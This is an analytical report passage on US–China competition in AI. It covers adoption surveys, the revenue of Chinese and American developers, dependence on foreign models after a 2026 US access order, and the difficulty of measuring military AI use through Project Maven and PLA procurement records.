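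He says Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots and industrial software. China ranked 83rd on a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2020–21, only 29 Chinese universities could train average AI engineers, compared with 159 American ones.

This evidence is weaker than the historical cases. Ding counts a university as able to train AI engineers if at least one of its researchers has published a paper at a leading AI conference. That measures research, and he says people rely too much on research measures. The robot evidence has also become less clear. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the United States had 393,700. China had more than five times as many in total,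 but only about 16% more per working-age person.

### Objections to the argument

Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers have ways to spot one early, such as counting how many different kinds of patent use its vocabulary.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions spread technology well, so analysts may decide that a country's institutions are good because the country succeeded. Ding concedes that he leaves this open, and notes that the right institutions have changed over time, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. This makes it harder to predict which country's schools and training will suit AI than to explain Britain's success afterwards.

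David Kang argues that China's size could make up for lower efficiency. It has four times as many people as America, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that a country's power depends on both economic size and efficiency, and that China's economy is still only about 65% as large as America's.

Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security, which would include its use by armed forces.

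AI may also give the leader a bigger advantage than past technologies did, because it can help to improve itself. A good AI model can write code and run experiments for the team building the next one, whereas steam engines did little to speed up the design of better steam engines. Wei and Solingen raise the related question of whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers quickly.

If each country's pace of progress depended only on how good its own models were, a follower would later speed up in the same way the leader did. It would stay the same number of months behind, but the gap in points would grow. The lag in months would also grow if the leader had more compute for its AI researchers, as the United States does.

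This objection is strongest if the leading country restricts foreign access to its best models. As long as American companies sell theirs abroad, a foreign firm can use a new model the day it comes out, and how well the firm's country spreads technology still matters.

### Do more people use AI in China or in the United States?

CSIS compiles three comparisons from 2024 and 2025, and the leading country differs among them. The table also includes full-implementation figures from Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate*.

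| Source and date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations that have fully implemented it | 24% | 19% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |

Figures can be roughly compared within a row, because the same organisation produced both, but not between rows, because "using AI" means something different in each. In the SAS survey, a larger share of Chinese than American firms used generative AI. But if the survey's figures for use and full implementation are both shares of all the firms, only about 23% of the Chinese users had fully implemented it, compared with about 37% of the American users.

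McKinsey's results suggest that respondents in Greater China and North America were about equally likely to use AI regularly for work. CSIS reports that 25% in Greater China and 15% in North America used it for work, while another 31% and 42% used it for both work and personal purposes. These figures add up to the totals of 56% and 57%, so the 25% and 15% are probably people who used AI only for work.

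Microsoft's percentages are higher for the United States, but they imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in America. The Chinese figure may be much too low. The journalist 张 cites data in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* showing that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has about 380 million monthly users. This number is more recent than Microsoft's, and it includes people outside working age and anyone who opened the app once in a month. But if most of these users are of working age, China's usage rate could be above the 31.3% that Microsoft gave for the United States in early 2026.

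The best survey of firms, reported in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, leaves out China. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but its effects on employment and productivity were still small. We can't compare these results with the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* because it covers just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees.

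The small effects fit Ding's view that the benefits of a general-purpose technology take a long time to arrive. They also mean that no country has yet gained a clear economic lead from its high rate of AI use.

The Chinese government's AI Plus programme explicitly aims to integrate AI across the economy, alongside investment in core industries and support for open-source platforms. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, says that China's own term, "general AI", emphasises goals such as higher manufacturing productivity.

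Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are working towards those goals. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a RAND study of AI developers in the two countries. The American firms were more concentrated in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese firms in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing and energy. But RAND counted developers, so the study doesn't measure how many factories bought their products.

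### Do downloads and revenue show who leads in use?

Chinese developers have spread their models abroad by publishing the weights. These models are widely used on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 46.4% of the tokens (small pieces of text) on OpenRouter and American models 35.7%. Anthropic processed only 14.8% but received more than half of the money spent there.

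OpenRouter's customers probably aren't typical, because the service suits developers who switch between models and compare prices. Ordinary users have less reason to care about price. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) found in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that most people around the world never encounter the price differences between American and Chinese chatbots, because both offer free versions.

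American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A survey would correctly count this as American adoption, though a Chinese company built the model.

In October 2026, however, Epoch AI reported that six leading Chinese firms earned about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The research firm Rhodium Group found nearly the same share for seven firms, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

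| Company | Epoch AI, billions of dollars a year | Rhodium, billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kuaishou | not included | 0.4 (the remainder) |
| **Total** | **11.0** | **10.7** |
| **Share of OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion** | **10.5%** | **10.2%** |

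This comparison leaves out Google and other American companies, as well as Chinese ones such as Tencent and Baidu, so it doesn't cover either country's whole industry. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out what AI earns in the companies' other businesses. Analysts calculate these annual figures by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Z.ai's figure rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, so an estimate only a few months old can be badly wrong.

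Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use the models. Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026) gives a cost of $0.04 to $0.50 per task for Chinese models, $1 to $2 for the top GPT models and $2 to $4 for Claude. At those prices, a Chinese developer would have to complete between 2 and 100 times as many tasks to earn the same amount. Chinese models could therefore earn a tenth as much as their rivals while completing more tasks, or far fewer.

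Developers of open-weight models don't earn most of what customers spend on them. Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price on 26 August 2026 and published its weights. Within a day 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September there were 26. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use rose by 17%. DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to 张's account of Epoch AI's report.

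Revenue is more useful for judging which companies can afford to build the next frontier model. The American companies earn far more, although Chinese developers can also raise money from investors, banks and the state.

### Being behind and being dependent

A country is behind in capability if its developers' best models are weaker than the leader's. It is dependent if another country could take away the AI that its people and firms use. China is behind in capability, but its people mostly use Chinese models, so an American ban on exporting models would have little direct effect on them. China depends more on foreign chips than on foreign models. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

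How dependent a country is comes down largely to how it gets its AI.

| Source of AI | What a foreign government could cut off | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign closed model, used over the internet | The model, within hours | None |
| Foreign open-weight model, run at home | New versions and new chips | About four to six months |
| The country's own model | New chips, unless it makes them | Probably the longest, outside the United States and China |

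Most countries rely heavily on closed American models. A survey of firms in Britain and three other countries found that 69% used AI, yet Stanford HAI credits Britain with only one notable model in 2025. Google DeepMind's London laboratory does not make Britain independent, because the laboratory's American owner has to follow American law. The European Union has its own developer, the French company Mistral AI.

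In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models. India does well on research counts but does not build frontier models. An Abu Dhabi institute has published its Falcon models since 2023.

Access to a foreign model can disappear quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

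A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

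Foreign customers lost less than they might have, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. American customers lost Fable 5 as well, so for most of that time a firm in Texas was no better off than one in Japan. An order against all American models would have been much more serious, because foreign firms would have had to fall back on open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI put six months behind.

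We can't tell from one short episode how often this will happen, and the order seems to have been about a security flaw, not trade. But the same month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A foreign company that relies on the newest American model now has to plan for losing it at a few hours' notice.

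### Are national models worth their cost?

Supporters of national models can point to June 2026 as evidence that a government running its hospitals or tax office on a foreign closed model could lose access overnight through a decision it had no say in. Building models also trains engineers, whom Ding considers essential for spreading a technology. And a country can adapt its own model to its language and laws.

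Open-weight models weaken the case for building a national model. A government can download one and keep using it whatever happens abroad, so a national model is only worth having if it does something that the best free model can't. Language is a weaker reason to build one than it used to be. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models have largely caught up with American ones in the number of languages they support. Training a leading model is also very expensive, and the country would have to keep paying to stay near the frontier. It would probably need foreign chips too. In January 2026, The Economist suggested in *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* that European governments may decide they have more to gain from encouraging adoption, and that open Chinese models would help.

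One risk of relying on free models is that developers may stop publishing them. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. These terms would not affect a government using the model for its own offices, because it would not be selling access. But Moonshot seems to be looking for ways to earn more from its open models, and future licences could be stricter.

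For most countries, the cheapest protection is probably to keep a good open-weight model running on computers within the country, with staff who know how to maintain it. This would cost much less than training a frontier model and would limit the damage from a sudden ban. A large, rich bloc like the European Union has a better case for also paying to develop its own models, because it can spread the cost over more users and has more to lose if free models stop being released.

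## Why is military use of AI harder to measure than research?

Surveys and company accounts give a rough idea of how much civilians use AI. Armed forces seldom answer outsiders' surveys, and they have good reason to keep quiet because an enemy who knows when a targeting system fails can plan around it. Researchers, by contrast, want to publish because their careers depend on other people reading their work. Public evidence therefore becomes scarcer as a technology moves from the laboratory towards combat, where it matters most to military power.

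### One capability from paper to combat

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find targets in drone video. At the time, its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The project's main product, the Maven Smart System, now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which weapon to use. The company Palantir supplies it.

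A system like this goes through about nine steps between a research paper and a war.

| Step | What an outsider can count | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Papers, authors, citations | Whether an armed force will use the method |
| Prototype | Press releases, some of the companies | Failed versions |
| Contract | Maximum price, dates, main supplier | How much anyone uses the product |
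| Testing | Some of the exercises | Error rates and the conditions that cause errors |
| Approval | The decision, if someone announces or leaks it | The evidence behind it |
| Fielding | Licences and user accounts | How many units use it routinely |
| Training | Courses and photographs | Hours per unit, and how well the unit did |
| Doctrine | Manuals and articles by officers | Whether units follow them |
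| Combat | Number of strikes | Mistakes, and what would have happened without AI |

Research papers are almost all public, but they rarely show how a method will be used. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that the same kind of image recognition tags holiday photographs and analyses drone video. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much image-recognition research is military by counting papers.

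Records of military AI have gaps from the start of development. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with software companies. Probasco found that at least 21 companies took part, and her interviews suggested there might have been as many as 70. Some started work before they had a contract, so contract records miss part of what they did.

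Contracts also record purchases, not use. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the Pentagon's 2024 contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System allowed spending of up to $480 million over five years, and a year later officials raised that limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The increase shows that officials expected more demand, but not how often soldiers used the system.

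The Pentagon's list of AI projects is incomplete too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported at least 685 projects in 2022, but noted that the list left out classified activities, which probably include some of the most important ones. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the Army had about 232 projects, of which only 23 (about 10%) had become procurement programmes, and the Navy had 215, of which only about 39 (18%) had procurement money.

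Test results are harder to find. Probasco left out operational details about Maven because the military still uses it. The 18th Airborne Corps tested new versions about every 90 days, in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. A single accuracy figure would therefore be a poor guide to how the system performs elsewhere.

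In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget line, in a memo that became public because DefenseScoop obtained a copy. DefenseScoop then asked all 11 of the military's combatant commands whether the change might disrupt their use of Maven. Only Northern Command, which defends North America, and Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, gave a clear answer, and both expected no trouble. Central Command, which covers the Middle East and so the air war against Iran, referred the reporter to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security. Some experts say officials overuse that reason, so outsiders can't tell from the refusal whether there was a success, a failure or little to report.

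Official user counts for Maven are plentiful and fairly consistent. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and cites Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. At that rate, Maven would have about 50,000 users in January 2026 and 127,000 by late September. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September.

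These numbers don't measure how many people use Maven to find targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced six to ten older data analysis tools and now also serves logistics and budgeting. Marines file routine situation reports in it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in one month before the summer training summit. On 1 October a new licence opened it to every command in the service, but it will take months to find out whether use grew.

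Information about training and doctrine comes mostly from the armed forces themselves. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one corps shows the software's detections to its whole staff in real time and uses them to decide which areas to watch. The article is useful evidence about that corps, but it doesn't show how many others do the same.

Public demonstrations are less reliable because the organisers choose what people see. The Department of War (the Pentagon) has described an exercise in which soldiers deployed a rocket launcher from a cargo plane while receiving target data through Maven. It was a real test, but a reader can't tell how many attempts it took. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's March video of Maven was an "extended Palantir commercial", and that viewers wrongly concluded AI was running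 the war in the Middle East.

Probasco gives the most impressive performance figure. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. But the soldiers were firing at practice targets in an exercise, while the Iraq cell was looking for people who were trying to hide.

The public figure for AI in combat is the number of strikes. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran. The campaign lasted 38 days, so they struck about 340 targets a day on average. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how many targets they would have hit without it and how many strikes were mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor,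 2026).

One mistake that became public anyway was a strike on the first day of the war that hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report, based on officials who spoke to the newspaper, that an unfinished investigation had found the United States responsible. The figure of 13,000 came without an official tally of targeting errors.

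The Pentagon has also disclosed how much text Maven's AI models processed. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports 20 billion tokens a day during the war, or nearly 60 million for every target struck. Token counts measure activity, and a badly designed tool could use as many tokens as a good one.

### Problems that openness would not solve

Some of these difficulties would remain even if the Pentagon published everything, because its own officials don't have the answers. GAO found in 2023 that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce and so could not assess it. According to CSIS, GAO found two years later that the Pentagon had no framework for tracking progress on its plan to connect the services' command systems. Maven is a central part of that plan.

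Military use of AI is harder to measure partly because "AI-enabled" has no agreed meaning. A manufacturer could use the label for a missile whose software sharpens the picture for the person who fires it, or for one that picks its own target. A list of AI-enabled weapons would count each once, though the second changes warfare far more. Even the name "Maven" is ambiguous, because people use it for both the software platform and the wider Pentagon programme, which does other AI work as well.

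Software is also invisible from outside. Analysts can count ships and aircraft in satellite photographs, but Horowitz notes that an armed drone that flies itself would look the same as one with a remote pilot. Looking at data centres doesn't help much either, because running a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

Military staff can now build their own tools without buying anything new. In an interview reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, a Transportation Command official said its specialists built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the war. One summarised the previous day's movements in 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Only about half of the applications are still in use. Purchase records would miss all of them, and counting everything the staff built would give about twice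 the number still in use. These figures come from one official's account.

Soldiers may also use civilian tools informally, such as a chatbot on a personal phone or an open-weight model on a laptop. Outsiders can't estimate how common this is, and commanders may not know either. Use of an approved chatbot is easier to count but hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, though that may be the total number of users. The users' work ranges from routine office tasks to combat operations.

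The hardest problem is that the value of a military tool depends on the opponent. An enemy learns to hide from a system, jam it or feed it false data, whereas a benchmark's questions stay the same when a model improves. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in stable institutional conditions that war may not provide. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. A system that worked well against Iran could do badly against a country with better jamming.

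### Who adopts a new way of fighting?

Since outsiders can't observe military use directly, they need a theory of which armed forces are likely to manage it. The best known is adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that adopting a military innovation takes money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Combining the two requirements gives four broad predictions:

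| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, so the inventor's lead is short | Newer or more flexible forces can overtake richer ones |
| **High cost** | Rich countries adopt it | Very few countries manage it, and their lead lasts |

Adopting the aircraft carrier was expensive and required navies to change a great deal. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, on which its senior officers had built their careers. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers in the same way and failed.

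Horowitz thinks Project Maven was comparatively easy to adopt because sorting drone video doesn't threaten anyone with high status. He contrasts it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, which the American military chose not to fund. If he is right, user counts tend to grow fastest for the uses of AI that change an armed force least. Steckler (2026), who studied the obstacles to autonomous drones, expects trust in AI systems to determine how widely the military uses them.

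The theory is hard to apply in advance because it requires measuring how flexible an organisation is. Horowitz used a group's age as the measure in his work on terrorist groups, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for international-relations scholars, object that size is a better one. Horowitz also warns that it is hard to know whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for ranking armed forces.

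### How quickly can a rival copy it?

A lead in military technology is worth more if rivals need a long time to copy it. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become much slower as weapons have grown more complex. Their reasoning, which they set out in an interview with Gady (2019), goes like this:

1. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a tiny flaw in one of them, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy it.
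2. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such flaws is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and never write it down.
3. Thousands of people each hold a small part of it, so a spy who steals the blueprints gets only some of what he needs.
4. An imitator therefore has to build up its own industry and experience, which takes decades.

Imperial Germany, a rising power before the First World War, built battleships comparable to Britain's. A century later, China was also rising but struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite help from foreign investment, trade and cyber-espionage. China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and Mauro Gilli said in 2019 that its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

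AI may be different because its most valuable part is software. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, compares it with the atomic bomb. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for almost a century, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because building one also requires enriched uranium and precision equipment. AI researchers publish their methods, companies release open-weight models, and the chips are commercial products, though export controls make them harder to get. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, programmers produced improved versions within weeks.

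Gilli and Gilli's record on drones should make us cautious about applying their argument to cheaper technology. In the same 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded and that reliable drones were much harder to develop than people thought. Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both sides used cheap drones in enormous numbers. These drones were often easy to shoot down or jam, as he had said, but they were cheap enough that both sides could afford to lose them.

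A model is only part of a military system, though, and the rest is slower to copy. According to CSIS, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A rival that downloaded a better image-recognition model would still have to connect its own satellites, radars and radios and train its staff to use the system. Dotterrer agrees that engineers who adapt a model to a military problem rely on knowledge specific to their organisation. Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge therefore probably holds for the complete system, while models themselves spread quickly.

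A small lead in models may matter less than the time an armed force takes to put a new model into service. Suppose the leading country's companies are seven months ahead of its rival's, but its armed forces need 36 months to field a model and the rival's need 24. The rival's troops would get the capability after 7 + 24 = 31 months, five months before the leader's. These numbers are invented, but The Cipher Brief says that armed forces take years to absorb AI.

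### What a count of tanks would have predicted in 1940

The German invasion of France in 1940 is a good test of equipment counts because both armies had modern tanks. Germany attacked on 10 May with about 2,400, against roughly 3,000 French tanks and several hundred more from France's allies. Many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns, while more than half of the German ones were light models, some armed only with machine guns.

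A simple model turns the count into a prediction. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when two forces of equal quality shoot at each other, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant. If all the tanks on both sides had met in one battle, France would have won with this many left:

√(3,000² − 2,400²) = 1,800

France signed an armistice within six weeks. Germany had concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and sent seven of them through the Ardennes, where the French defences were weak. France had spread many of its tanks among infantry units, and its heavy armoured divisions were only a few months old. Many French tanks also had no radio, and the commander often had to load and fire the gun himself. Daniels and Chang describe the German method as a new way of using motor vehicles and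 radios.

Lanchester's model can show how much organisation matters. Suppose the French tanks had met the 2,400 German ones in three groups of 1,000, one group at a time. Germany would have had about 2,180 tanks left after the first battle, 1,940 after the second and 1,660 after the third, and France would have had none. The number and quality of the tanks are the same as before, but Germany wins instead of France.

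German aircraft, slow French commanders and luck all contributed to France's defeat in 1940, so it doesn't prove that organisation alone decided the campaign. But a tank count would have pointed to a French advantage and left out most of what mattered. A count of AI licences or contracts today has the same weakness. It can show that two armed forces have similar equipment, but not which one would use it better.

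### What would be worth measuring

A more informative measure than the number of accounts would be the share of battalions, ships or squadrons that routinely use a system, out of those that are supposed to. For Maven, this would separate the units that use it to find targets from the people who use it to file reports. The same kind of measure would have shown how few French tank units had working radios in 1940.

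Hours of training would show whether units can use the AI systems they have. Only training on the current version of a system, together with the other units they would fight alongside, should count, because a classroom course in operating the software is much less demanding. Even these figures can mislead, since a badly designed system needs more training than a good one.

The time from a software update to its use in the field would show how fast an armed force can react when an enemy adapts. According to the Modern War Institute, the 18th Airborne Corps worked in 90-day cycles, and a 2026 Pentagon memo sets a target of 30 days for bringing in newly released commercial models. The memo also tells officials to measure how long each cycle takes and how quickly units adopt new tools. The measurement should end when ordinary units are using the update, not when a laboratory has approved it.

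Performance in exercises against an opponent would be the most valuable measure. The opposing side would have to be free to jam signals, use decoys and change tactics midway. Units would do the same task with and without the AI system, and evaluators would record wrong targets as well as speed. Armed forces do run exercises with opposing forces, but they have little reason to publish the results, because a list of the tricks that fooled the system would help an enemy.

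## What is known about AI in the American and Chinese armed forces?

Neither the United States nor China publishes full figures on how many of its military units use AI, how they train with it or how well it works against an opponent. Researchers study the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, mainly through its public procurement notices and articles by its officers and engineers. For the American forces, they use audits, official statements and evidence from a recent war. The American evidence is richer, but much of it comes from officials and suppliers with an interest in making the technology look good.

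### What the PLA buys

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation (modern machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and intelligentisation (AI and other new technologies). The PLA's published goal for 2027 is to accelerate all three together. That goal is too vague for anyone to show that the PLA has missed it, so the PLA's purchases are more informative.

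The best-known studies of those purchases come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9% of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, waging information warfare, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

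CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* still quoted this figure in December 2026, alongside an estimate that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024. The AI figure is a poor guide to spending today because it comes from purchases made two years before ChatGPT came out.

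McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts from 2023 and 2024. (Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to work for its armed forces.) The notices name 1,560 winners, of which 338 won at least two contracts.

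Of those 338, 243 were companies that declare no state ownership, though some probably have hidden ties to the state. Together they won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but the state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, against $170,000 for the other companies. The leading state-owned supplier, CETC, which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts. The leading private supplier, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including contracts for a speech translation system and a tool to help commanders make decisions.

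The PLA also seems to be buying more AI. It published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%. The contracts CSET found for 2020 are not comparable with these figures, because the later study used a different search and counted items such as virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems. Some of the apparent growth since 2020 would therefore come from the change of method.

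### What the notices leave out

Public notices omit classified purchases, and the disclosed sums suggest that the omissions are large. Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 gave a value, totaling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If the other contracts were worth the same on average, the total would be about $732 million over two years, or $366 million a year. That is less than a quarter of CSET's older estimate of $1.6 billion. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the PLA's spending on AI doesn't appear in public notices.

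The PLA's most important AI contracts are probably missing from the public record. Companies that do well on a public contract can get follow-up work through invitation-only contracts that the PLA doesn't publish. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, the documents in which the PLA invites companies to bid, and found none for a major weapons system. Most of the requests had small budgets and often gave the supplier only three to six months, so many were probably for prototypes.

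The PLA's requests are better evidence of what it wants than its contracts are, but weaker evidence of what it uses, because it may not buy anything. Probasco and colleagues found repeated requests for software to detect American ships and submarines, to interfere with satellite signals and to make deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek's models and include "intelligent attack" functions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

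Some notices may also describe competition that did not take place. McFaul and colleagues found that private companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for and state-owned companies 63%, which they took as a sign that the state-owned companies face real competition. But the notices list only the three best bids. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities from procurement in one of its regional commands for coordinating their bids on two research projects. Three of them belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA that won 114 of the contracts in the CSET data. We don't know how common such coordination is, but if it is common, the success rates are weak evidence of competition.

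### Are the records harder to obtain?

Researchers have lost access to some of these sources. In 2021 CSET put its raw contract data online, so anyone could check the count of 343. In 2026 Probasco and colleagues left out citations to individual requests because the documents were sensitive and no longer accessible online. The PLA posted the notices about the four universities only briefly.

It has also become harder to find out who owns a supplier. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* describes how Qichacha, a corporate database that American government researchers had used, began to require a Chinese phone number. A rival database worked only for users in mainland China. Erickson (2024), in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends an article from the CIA's journal on what its author calls China's "thickening information fog".

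Some Chinese procurement records are still available, though. C4ADS analysed contracts dated up to 15 January 2026 for its count of restricted Nvidia chips. The bigger danger is that researchers will misread a trend. If the PLA publishes fewer notices next year, researchers won't be able to tell from the notices alone whether it is buying less AI or buying more and publishing less.

Even complete purchase records would not show what happened after a purchase. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing ordered four Nvidia workstations in 2022 as part of a construction contract. The records do not show whether the PLA ever received the restricted equipment its units ordered.

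### How far has the PLA got?

Chinese experts describe many obstacles to their military's use of AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to using it. PLA members wrote 20 of these, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI.

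Chinese military writers often complain about data. Some from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that sailors still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it, so other units can't use it to train their systems. Others noted that China had not fought a war in over four decades and so had no combat data, and that its exercises were less intense than real fighting. They also criticised the quality of Chinese sensors and the PLA's testing of new systems, and worried about whether communications would survive a war.

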